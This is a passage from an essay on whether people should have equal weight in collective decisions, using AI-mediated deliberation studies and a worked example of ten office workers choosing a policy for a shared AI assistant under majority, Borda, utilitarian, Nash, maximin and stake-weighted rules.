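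It is also unclear what protecting an ideal involves. A town can protect the vegetarian from having to act against her conscience by never making her cook or eat meat, without giving her a say over her neighbour's dinner. If she wants that say, it is for the sake of the animals, and she has to argue for it on their behalf.

Some of Mansbridge's argument does apply to moral disagreements, because people often have interests at stake in the moral claims they make. A mill owner may sincerely believe that long hours are good for children's characters. Nobody can reliably tell how much his belief depends on his profits, so the children's parents have reason to want as much power as he has, even if the debate is entirely about morals. The same difficulty makes the votes hard to interpret because, as in Wolff's case of mixed motives, the count may combine what Mansbridge calls "apples and oranges".

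The argument from equal respect also applies to moral questions, because a group that gives everyone an equal vote shows that it thinks everyone's judgement is worth asking for. But Mansbridge believes that groups can show respect in other ways, so this reason for equal votes is weaker than the need for protection.

### Agreement without a meeting

People who disagree about morals may have less reason to insist on equal votes, but they have more reason to try to persuade each other. Doing this face to face can go wrong, as it did at Selby and Helpline, where confident speakers gained influence and people hid conflicts to keep the peace. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a different setting, in which an AI system mediates between people who never speak to each other. They named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*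 (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

Participants usually worked in groups of five. Each had five minutes to write an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted sixteen statements that tried to express the group's common ground. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system gave each member's predicted ranking equal weight and combined them with the Schulze method, an election rule that picks any option that would beat every other option head to head. The system repeated this to produce several winners, which the participants then ranked themselves. They wrote private criticisms of the top statement, the system drafted new statements that took the criticisms into account, and the participants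 ranked again.

In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for popular statements. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this result may be weak evidence of how the machine compares with skilled ones.

The effect on people's opinions matters more here. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the three main experiments. In the first, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement didn't change. So the mediation seems to have increased agreement, which reading other people's views alone did not.

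Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much influence minorities had on the statements. They placed each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement and calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36.

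People's own views, though, tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Repetition probably doesn't explain this, since groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority. But we can't tell from the figures whether people were persuaded or simply gave way. Writing in private spares them an open quarrel, but they still read a statement meant to speak for their group, and some may adjust their views to fit it.

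The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. On prisons and asylum, most participants were judging what was right for others, and giving participants' views equal weight did not give prisoners or asylum seekers any say.

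### What a minority can block

An average weight of 0.36 doesn't guarantee anything to a particular minority. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the Schulze method because it readily overrides a minority for even a slight majority. They imagine that a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method would choose the insulting statement if voters saw the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority preferred the insult.

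They propose a different standard, the *proportional veto core*, from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the possible statements to it. For example, 40% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60% of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. Such a statement can be found by starting with one more statement than there are voters and letting each voter in turn strike out the one they like least. Each person gets one veto, so this is also a form of equal weighting.

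On a single yes-or-no question, this doesn't help the forty in the earlier example. To block an answer, they would have to prefer more than 60% of the options to it, and the only other answer is half of the options. But suppose the group settles all ten questions as one package and everyone cares only about how many questions they win. The forty win at least five questions in 638 of the 1,024 possible packages, or 62%, so they can block every package that gives them four wins or fewer. The sixty can do the same, since they need to prefer only 40%. Only packages in which each side wins five remain. With equal weight for each person, the forty may therefore win no questions, four or five, depending on the rule. The sixty could reasonably complain that five is too many for a minority of 40%.

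The result also depends on what counts as a possible option. Nobody can list every statement a group might make, so Chooi and colleagues weight statements by how likely a chosen source, such as a language model, is to produce them. Whoever chooses the source influences how much each veto is worth, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the choice broadly acceptable. In their experiments, which used preferences ChatGPT generated for invented people, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements far from the core.

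In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members of the original Habermas Machine team write that combining people's rankings in a different way could amplify minority voices. They also point out that the model that predicts these rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Their simulated votes count as much as anyone's but may not be the votes they would have cast, an inequality that no counting rule can fully remove. Staff who doubted their verbal skills also had less power at Helpline, although there everyone could see who was speaking.

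Other critics object to the machine's aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Mansbridge's later work suggests a similar worry, because she judges a discussion partly by how well it clarifies conflicts. The team answered in the 2024 study that a group statement can include a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. But the 2026 paper warns that in large groups, selecting for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Everyone might sign such a statement, but readers could not tell from it who had conceded what.

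## An assistant shared by ten people: seven rules compared

In the example of the sixty and the forty, the minority could win none, four or five of the questions, depending on the rule, although every rule gave each person equal weight. A smaller invented case with more options shows how far such rules can differ. Ten people in an office share an AI assistant, which needs a single policy on matters such as whose messages it may read and when it may interrupt. Six people, each called X, have the same preferences. Three others, each called Y, share a different set, and the last person is Z. Policy A is what the X people would write for themselves, E is what the Y people and Z would write, and B, C and D are compromises. The table gives each person's utility for each policy. For now, we assume the numbers are on a common scale, so a 5 represents the same utility for Z as for an X.

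| Policy | Each of six X | Each of three Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 |

### What each rule picks

If everyone votes for their favourite, A gets six votes out of ten. A also beats each of the other policies six to four head-to-head. The other four people get nothing from A, and the ballots don't show that each X would lose only 2 by moving to B.

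The *Borda count* uses whole rankings. With five policies, each person gives 4 points to their favourite, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0. B is second for the X and Y people and fourth for Z, so it gets 6 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 1 = 28 points. A gets 24, C 20, E 16 and D 12. Each person gives a policy one point for every rival they rank below it, so B wins 28 of its 40 comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), shows that standard reward models rank answers in much the same way. It describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. That is usually a fair description, but Z does object strongly to B, and one person in ten can't lower its score much.

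Borda scores also depend on which other policies are available. If someone withdraws C and D, A gets 12 points, B gets 10 and E gets 8. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Adding up utilities also favours B. Its total is 6 × 8 + 3 × 7 + 1 = 70, ahead of C with 64, A with 60, D with 50 and E with 40. Moving from C to B lowers Z's utility by 3 and raises that of each of the other nine people by 1, so the total rises by 6.

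The *Nash product*, from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. A person's gain is what they get under a policy minus what they get at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the ten can't agree. Suppose that without an agreement the office loses the assistant, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. Then B scores 8⁶ × 7³ × 1, or about 89.9 million, and C scores 7⁶ × 6³ × 4, or about 101.6 million. D scores about 9.8 million, and A and E score zero because someone gains nothing. C wins because multiplication makes proportional changes count. Moving from C to B multiplies the nine people's part of the product by about 3.5, but it cuts Z's part to a quarter.

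The choice of disagreement point can change the result. If each X person could fall back on another assistant worth 5, the X people would gain only 3 from B and 2 from C. B would then win with a product of 250,047 to C's 55,296. This rule gives people more of what they want when they have a better alternative, which may realistically predict how they would bargain but is less obviously fair.

*Maximin* selects the policy under which the worst-off person has the highest utility. The lowest utilities are 0 under A and E, 1 under B, 4 under C and 5 under D, so it selects D. Nine of the ten people would prefer C, because moving from C to D takes 2 from each X and 1 from each Y, while Z gains only 1.

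Under *random dictatorship*, the office draws one person's name and adopts that person's favourite. A has a 60% chance of winning and E has a 40% chance. An X gets 6 on average, and Y and Z get 4. C would give them 7, 6 and 4, so nobody would do worse on average by agreeing to C instead. For this reason, some bargaining proposals use the draw only as a disagreement point. The draw's main attraction is that nobody can gain by lying about what they want. If the office instead added up utilities, the X people could claim that B, C and D are worth nothing to them, and A would then beat E by 60 to 40.

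The last rule adds utilities after *normalisation*, which in its simplest form rescales each person's numbers so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10. Here B wins again, because everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 10. But suppose Z had written 0, 10, 40, 50 and 100 for the same five policies. The plain sum would then choose E with 130 points, so Z's numbers alone would have changed the outcome for all ten people. Normalising divides Z's numbers by ten and makes B the winner again. This is a correction if Z merely likes big numbers, but if Z is blind and relies on the assistant all day, it may discard the most important fact about the case, which is that Z has much more at stake than the others.

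*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) calls the plain sum's sensitivity to a few people's strong preferences "fanaticism". Under the Nash product, C stays ahead after this change if the disagreement point stays at zero, because Z's larger numbers multiply every policy's product by ten.

Normalising also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the office drops D and E. C is now the worst option for an X, so after rescaling, an X's scores are 10 for A, 3.3 for B and 0 for C. The normalised totals are 60 for A, 52.5 for B and about 36 for C, so A wins. B would still win under the plain sum.

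| Rule | What everyone has equally | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | One vote | A |
| Borda count | The same points to hand out | B |
| Sum of utilities | The same value for each unit gained | B |
| Sum after normalisation | The same distance between worst and best | B |
| Nash product | The same value for each proportional gain | C |
| Maximin | The same claim to help when worst off | D |
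| Random dictatorship | The same chance of deciding | A (60%) or E (40%) |

All seven rules are anonymous, yet each of the five policies can win under at least one of them. So giving the ten people equal weight doesn't determine which policy the assistant should follow.

Three of the rules differ only in how strongly they penalize inequality. Moore and colleagues use a family of rules from the economist Hervé Moulin, with a parameter α. In its usual form, the rule raises each person's utility to the power 1 − α, divides the result by 1 − α, and picks the policy with the largest total. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. As α approaches 1, the ranking becomes that of the Nash product, and as α grows without limit, it becomes that of maximin. In the office, B wins until α reaches about 0.93, C wins from there to about 11, and D wins above that. People who all accept equal weight may still disagree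 about α, because equal weighting doesn't determine which value is right.

### Majority rule between two options

If A and B are the only policies on offer, there is a strong argument for taking a vote. Only majority rule meets the four conditions of May's theorem, and the proof is short. If a rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter. When the votes split five to five, swapping the two options doesn't change the counts, so a rule that treats the options alike has to declare a tie. If one voter then switches to A, a positively responsive rule has to make A the winner, and further votes for A can't undo that. So the option with more votes must win.

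With two options, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. A wins by six to four under majority rule. The sum is nevertheless higher for B, at 70 to 60, because under A the X people are 12 units better off in total and the others are 22 worse off. This doesn't contradict May's theorem, which covers only rules based on which option each person prefers, not on how much each has at stake.

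The theorem also doesn't extend to three or more options. Suppose one person ranks three policies P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so each policy loses to another in a majority vote. The office avoids this only because the six X people agree on everything and can outvote the rest.

### Harsanyi's two arguments

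Harsanyi defended the sum in two papers. According to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), his 1953 paper sketches an argument about an impartial observer in a few lines, and his 1955 paper returns to the argument and adds a theorem about combining preferences.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how researchers apply this *aggregation theorem* to AI. Suppose that everyone chooses between risky prospects by expected utility, meaning that they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose that the AI does so too, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

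U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights don't depend on x. Other versions of the theorem require the AI to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody is. In the office, a coin toss between A and E gives each person either 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5, while D gives everyone 5 for certain. All ten are therefore indifferent between D and the toss, so the AI must be too, and D's value to the AI has to lie exactly halfway between A's and E's. The sum meets this requirement, since D's total of 50 is halfway between A's 60 and E's 40. The Nash product is about 9.8 million for D and zero for both A and E, so an AI that maximised the expected product would prefer D to the toss, although none of the ten people does. An AI that maximised the expected utility of the worst-off person would also prefer D.

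Someone who likes maximin can avoid this by applying it to people's expected utilities. The toss then scores 5, the same as D. But it also scores higher than A and E, its only possible results, and no expected-utility maximiser can rank a gamble above each of its possible results. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond took this as a reason to reject Harsanyi's premise. A toss gives both camps a chance, and he held that a society may value that fairness. His objection seems to me the best reason to doubt the theorem's use here. Expected utility is plausible for one person deciding about her own life, but it is less clear that a group has to be indifferent to how it distributes chances.

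Even if we accept all the premises, the theorem doesn't require equal weights. Z could have a weight of ten or a tenth. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds the condition that social preferences treat users symmetrically and obtains the plain sum, which it uses to justify training AI systems on the total of users' utilities. But this condition, like May's theorem, assumes equal treatment, so it gives someone who doubts equal treatment no reason to accept it.

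The weights are also hard to interpret. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices if we multiply all her utilities by ten, so we can't tell from her choices alone which scale is right. Giving Z a weight of ten when Z's utilities run from 0 to 10 has the same effect as giving Z a weight of one when they run from 0 to 100. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports the criticism that the weights in the theorem therefore have no meaning of their own. The office can't check whether it is weighting everyone's utilities equally until it has decided how to compare a unit of utility for Z with a unit for an X.

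In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagines a person choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the ten she will turn out to be. If she thinks each is equally likely, her expected utility is a tenth of the sum of their utilities, which is 7 for B, 6.4 for C, 6 for A, 5 for D and 4 for E. So she picks B. Each person's utility has the same weight because she has the same chance of being any of them.

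The blog post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi published this idea before Rawls, who made it popular and used it to argue for protecting the worst-off. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would be cautious about a choice that could ruin their lives. In the office, his caution would favour D, which is rather extreme if the person who gets 4 under C would still be doing reasonably well. She would have more reason to avoid B if getting a 1 meant losing her job because the assistant kept exposing her medical messages, but a utility of 1 may not describe how bad that would be.

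The veil doesn't remove the need for comparable utilities either. To choose between B and C, the person behind it has to judge whether being Z with a 1 instead of a 4 is worse than being an X with a 7 instead of an 8, and by how much. Two people trying to be impartial might judge this differently. Mongin examined several ways of removing the dependence on a particular observer and found that one leads to a weighted sum whose weights needn't be equal.

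People sometimes have good evidence for comparing how much is at stake for different people. They can see that someone who can't read a screen depends on the assistant more than someone who uses it to book lunch. Comparing moral convictions is harder. If one person thinks that reading colleagues' messages is harmless and another thinks it is a serious wrong, the office might ask both to rate the strength of their views out of 10. But it isn't clear what would make one person's 10 equal to the other's, or why stronger feelings should make a view count for more if the question is what is right. Harsanyi's arguments are therefore most convincing when the ten disagree about how well each policy serves them, and much less convincing when they disagree about morals.

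### What people choose when the rules disagree

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) suggest that researchers should measure how people think about compromises before programming assistants to decide for groups. Moore and colleagues did this for the sum and the Nash product. They asked people to imagine that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal would reduce the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or add years of life. In the main set of scenarios, every group gained 1, 51 or 101 units, and participants chose the "best compromise".

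In one scenario, the first proposal saved the three groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per visit, the second saved them 1, 101 and 101, and the third saved them 51 each. The second proposal has the highest sum, at 203 compared with 153 for the third. The third has the highest Nash product, at 132,651 compared with 10,201 for the second.

The participants were adults in the United States who worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Moore and colleagues first gave 3,239 people a test on reading charts and kept the 646 who answered everything correctly. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest area had the largest sum. A second group saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest volume had the largest product. A third group saw both charts, and the fourth saw neither.

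| Charts | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in each column. The preference for the product is clear, and it was strongest among people who saw only the chart that displays the sum, so the charts probably didn't cause it. The answers from people who saw no charts are harder to interpret. Only 42% of them matched the option that both rules recommended, which suggests that many people found the numbers confusing.

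How the participants decided is less certain. Moore and colleagues don't think that people multiplied in their heads. They also tested a modified sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality between groups. With a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, this sum never gave a different answer from the product in the main set of scenarios, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Participants preferred the product to modified sums with smaller or larger penalties, and to maximin. The results therefore support a moderate concern about inequality, but not multiplication in particular.

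A defender of the sum can accept this result. The experiment treats saving 101 dollars as almost twice as good as saving 51, but the first fifty dollars may matter more to a patient than the next fifty. Moore and colleagues note that maximising a product of numbers is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. So a participant who thinks each extra dollar or year matters less than the last could choose the option with the highest product and still be adding up utilities. This explanation is plausible for the answers about money and somewhat less plausible for those about years of life.

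The groups were also always the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose C over B when nine people lose by it and one gains. The word "compromise" may also have led participants to avoid options that leave someone with almost nothing. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal was best.

Moore and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the product's option in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on the description, and never chose the sum's option. Claude 3 behaved similarly, while the older davinci-002 did no better than chance. The models differed from people when the rules agreed. In the main set, GPT-4 chose the option both rules selected in only 40% to 45% of these cases, or 65% when given the description of the product. People without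 charts did just as badly, but charts helped them much more than the descriptions helped GPT-4. GPT-4 could do both calculations when asked for the largest area or volume, so its poor results don't come from an inability to do the arithmetic. Its choice of the product's option when the rules disagreed is therefore weak evidence that it reasons about compromise as people do.

These models are now old. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested twenty newer ones on a different task and found that most favoured efficiency over equality. Each model had to hand out a long series of jobs to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. Giving the jobs to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the money, but spreading them around was fairer, because Shi and colleagues counted receiving work as the recipients' welfare. On a fairness scale from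 0 to 1, the twenty models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while assigning the jobs at random scored 0.82.

Shi and colleagues describe this tendency as utilitarian, but output for the money isn't the same as the recipients' total welfare, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. They also found that threats or temptations in the prompt could make the models share more equally. A model's choices in either experiment may depend heavily on how someone describes the task, which is a reason not to let it choose the office's rule on its own.

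In many cases the choice of rule makes no difference. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the product to three existing datasets of moral judgements. The two rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) in one dataset, and in about 1% or less of cases in the other two. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety test built on simple games, defines the sum, maximin and a version of the Nash product, finds that they mostly agree, and reports only the sum. This is a sensible shortcut for a test, but a policy that governs millions of conversations will still have to handle many of the rare cases where the rules disagree. In one such case, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, to help the couple make up. A language model listed ten relevant values, such as loyalty to a friend and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. With the same weights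 on these values, the sum came out against sending the flowers and the product came out in favour.

### Norms instead of totals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think combining preferences is the wrong aim. They use "equal weighting" for the naive form of this, in which developers collect people's preferences and count them all the same. Some of their objections concern what the preferences are about. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Developers who count the answers equally might learn how to please the most users, but not whether the model ought to write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their equally weighted judgements of harm will cause harm. It might be better to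 give more weight to the people the harm affects, partly because they tend to know more about it.

These examples count against the choice of which answers to combine more than against combining answers at all. The developers could have asked users what the model should do given authors' rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, because they think a rule for combining answers can be useful as long as nobody mistakes its output for the final standard of what is right.

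Their objection to making humanity's total preferences the goal goes further. People's values may not fit on one scale, even within a single life, so there may be no correct number to put in the table for Z. Finding and satisfying everyone's preferences would also be too complex for any central planner. The companies and governments able to build one have little incentive to make it impartial, so it would more likely serve them.

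Instead, they want each AI system to follow norms that suit its role and that the people concerned have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. This view is *contractualist*, meaning that a norm is justified because people could agree to it on fair terms, not because it produces the largest total. In the strongest version, a norm must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Contractualism doesn't need a ranking of every possible outcome, and it lets different systems serve people with different values.

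The office can use some of this advice. If the assistant only drafts letters, each person can have their own settings, so the ten don't need a common policy. They might also agree that it should never read private messages, even if they can't agree on a number for how bad that would be. But if it answers the shared phone or schedules everyone's meetings, one person's settings affect the others, so the ten still have to choose a common policy.

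Requiring agreement rules out some policies but doesn't settle which to choose. A and E leave some people with nothing, so those people have no reason to accept them. Everyone is better off with B, C or D than with no assistant. To choose among them, the ten could ask who has the strongest complaint. Z would lose 3 if they chose B over C, while nobody would lose more than 1 if they chose C over B. Each X would lose 2 if they chose D over C, while Z would lose only 1 if they chose C over D. C also beats A and E on this test, so it is probably the policy that people would find hardest to reject. However, Z's loss of 3 is a bigger complaint than an X's loss of 1 only if their utilities are comparable. And since the test compares individual losses without adding them up, C would still win if the assistant had a thousand X users instead of six, which many people would find hard to accept.

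Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can sometimes compare people's losses, as when wearing a mask is a nuisance for one person but protects another from severe illness. They hold that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide. That seems right, but a contractualist who relies on these comparisons has to provide that justification too.

People can also disagree about which norms to adopt. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution for an AI system itself combines people's preferences, this time about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. If six people in the office want the norm "interrupt whenever it is useful" and four want "never interrupt", someone again has to decide how much weight each person gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on principles much more easily than on a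 scale for all outcomes, and that a system can follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to when they haven't actually agreed. The point about principles is convincing for broad safety standards but weaker where people accept the same words and apply them differently, as they may with "avoid harm". Predicting a hypothetical agreement also requires an assumption about how much each person could hold out for. If the assistant already runs on policy A, for example, the six X people can refuse to agree to anything else.

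## Votes in proportion to what each person stands to lose

If Z is blind and relies on the office assistant all day, giving each person one vote doesn't reflect that Z has far more at stake than the others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give Z more votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they propose that "power should be distributed in proportion to people's stakes in the decision". A person's stakes depend on how differently the options would affect her interests, meaning her flourishing and not just her finances, so strong feelings about an issue aren't enough.

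Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat equal votes as appropriate in the special case where stakes are roughly equal. They think this is a reasonable assumption about national elections, so they accept one vote each there. They say the usual argument that equal respect requires equal power depends on an unstated assumption that stakes are roughly equal. When stakes clearly differ, equal votes are hardly respectful, because they let people whom a decision barely affects control those it would affect greatly.

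Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal builds on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Proportionality adds that her say should be in proportion to her stake. This fits some familiar practices better than equal power for everyone, which would give people in Lima a vote on bus routes in Oslo. It also fits individual rights, because when only one person has a stake in a choice, such as what she believes, she gets all the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also accept a less familiar consequence, that some kind of world government should decide issues that affect the whole world.

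The case for giving more votes to people with more at stake doesn't extend to people with more competence. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but knowing more doesn't give someone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still influence a decision by persuading the voters.

### Turning stakes into votes

*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) gives an example based on a housing dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city votes on whether to allow taller buildings. Of every 100 residents, 10 are renters who may lose their homes without the new flats, and approval is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90 are homeowners worried about property values, and rejection is worth 1 to each of them. If everyone has one vote, the proposal loses by 90 to 10, but if votes are in proportion to stakes, it passes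 by 1,000 to 90.

With more than two options, one number per person is not enough. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove their main result for a rule that compares options two at a time and sets new weights for each pair. In a choice between x and y, a person's number of votes is

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where I(x) measures how well x serves her interests. Suppose first that f leaves the numbers unchanged. Then each side's votes equal what its members would gain in total, so the option with the larger sum of interests wins. In the office, B now beats A by 22 votes to 12. Z has one vote in that comparison, three when the choice is between B and C, and six when it is between C and E. Since every comparison follows the same totals, the results can't go round in a circle as they can under ordinary majority rule.

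Brighouse and Fleurbaey can also use the function f to give extra weight to the worse off. If f is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as interests increase, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If f is the square root, someone whose interests would rise from 1 to 4 gets one vote, and so does someone whose interests would rise from 9 to 16. In the office's choice between B and C, the nine people who prefer B had nine votes to Z's three, but with square roots they have about 1.7 to Z's one. B still wins, but C would win if f were more strongly curved.

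Without such priority, voting by stakes would give lentils every night to the household that shares a cook, as adding up utilities did. If the three instead chose a menu for the whole month and used square roots, the winning menu would have 13 nights of stew and 17 of lentils.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote after an official has measured the stakes, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which option is best for her. A city may know that a new tram line will greatly affect the people along its route without knowing whether they want it.

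### Z's weight decides the policy

The office could also keep adding up utilities and multiply Z's by a weight for Z's higher stakes. The totals for the five policies would then be:

| Z's weight | A | B | C | D | E | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 64 | 50 | 40 | B |
| 4 | 60 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 70 | C |
| 10 | 60 | 79 | 100 | 95 | 130 | E |

B wins up to a weight of 3, C wins between 3 and 5, and E wins above 5. Whoever measures Z's stakes can therefore determine which of the three policies wins, and only a very good measure of disability and dependence would distinguish a weight of 4 from a weight of 6. At a weight of 10, the six X people get nothing, although their stakes haven't changed.

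The result also depends on whether the weight applies to utilities or to votes. If everyone votes for their favourite and Z's ballot counts w times, A has six votes and E has 3 + w. A wins if w is below 3 and E wins if it is above 3, so the compromises never win. At a weight of 4, the office gets C if it weights utilities and E if it weights ballots.

The housing vote is much less sensitive to errors in estimating stakes. Ten renters outvote ninety homeowners if each renter's vote counts more than nine times as much as a homeowner's, so an official who estimated the ratio at 20 instead of 100 would still get the right result. Flanigan and colleagues prove a similar result for elections in general. Under a voting rule that uses only rankings and no randomness, the best option's total utility can exceed the winner's by any factor. If ballots count in proportion to stakes and the option with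 the most weighted first choices wins, the best of five options has at most five times the winner's total utility. If the stakes estimates are off by up to a factor of two, the limit rises to ten times.

Rough estimates can therefore prevent the worst mistakes. They can't be relied on to choose between B, C and E.

### An equal total for everyone

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, discuss people who can vote in two countries and argue that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe the proposal as letting a person vote wherever decisions affect her interests, provided that her fractions of a vote add up to the same total as everyone else's. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could cast half a vote in each. Goodin and Tanasoca object to giving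 people more votes for having more material interests because this would undermine the equality that democracy is supposed to provide.

Angell and Huseby would instead set each person's weight separately for each decision, in proportion to how much it affects her. They appeal to autonomy, arguing that people should author their own lives and, where a decision has to be collective, at least co-author it. They imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if each person has one vote, but pass with proportional weights, so everyone gets the result that matters most to them.

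Giving everyone the same total vote would probably work just as well in that example, because each person would put most of it towards her own proposal. The two schemes give different results when some people have more at stake overall. With equal totals, a woman who depends on the local bus, clinic and library would have to split her vote between three decisions, while a neighbour who cares only about parking could use his whole vote on that. Angell and Huseby accuse Goodin and Tanasoca of equalising voting power for its own sake, regardless of its effect on people's lives. But equal totals also limit the influence of a landlord with interests in thirty towns. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake does not always mean having a strong interest, and that poorer people often have strong interests on the other side. They accept that some rich people would still have more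 influence.

They also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's extra weight for the worse off. A disadvantaged voter might use her extra votes to elect a candidate who makes her worse off, which would give her even more votes at the next election. People also disagree about what justice requires, so building one theory of justice into the weights takes that question away from the voters.

The point about disagreement is strong, but it also counts against Angell and Huseby. They say that a gain in autonomy matters more for someone who has little of it, which also gives priority to the worse off, measured in autonomy instead of well-being. They also object that two equally well-off people would get equal votes under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme even if the decision barely affected one of them. This seems to be a misreading, because votes in the formula above depend on the difference a decision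 makes, so someone it barely affects gets very few.

Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, define an equal say by how much other people lose from it. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who measured what a person uses by how much others would have valued it. A person's power is the welfare that everyone else loses when society makes its choice with her rather than without her. Everyone should be able to impose the same loss, so it takes more of a person's power to move an issue that other people care about a lot.

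Giving people votes in proportion to what they stand to lose requires a common scale for utilities. Immorlica and colleagues argue that there is no true scale to discover when people don't pay money, so they choose the scale on which a little more power is worth the same to everybody. For a certain class of utilities and a very large population, they prove that some outcome gives everyone equal power and maximizes total welfare on this scale, but they don't give a procedure for finding it.

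Their scale removes differences in how much people have at stake overall. If someone starts to care twice as much about every issue, the scale halves her numbers and the outcome stays the same. With a single issue, the outcome is the median of what people want. If a town votes on when bars must close, the median voter's hour wins, no matter how badly the noise disturbs a night nurse who lives above a bar. This is a sophisticated form of equal weighting, much closer to Goodin and Tanasoca's equal totals than to votes in proportion to stakes.

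### Buying votes at a rising price

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care by paying for votes. Posner explains in *Voting Squared* that a voter pays the square of the number of votes she casts, so one vote costs $1 and three cost $9. He and the economist Glen Weyl think quadratic voting should play a role in democratic politics, because a passionate minority could then outvote an indifferent majority.

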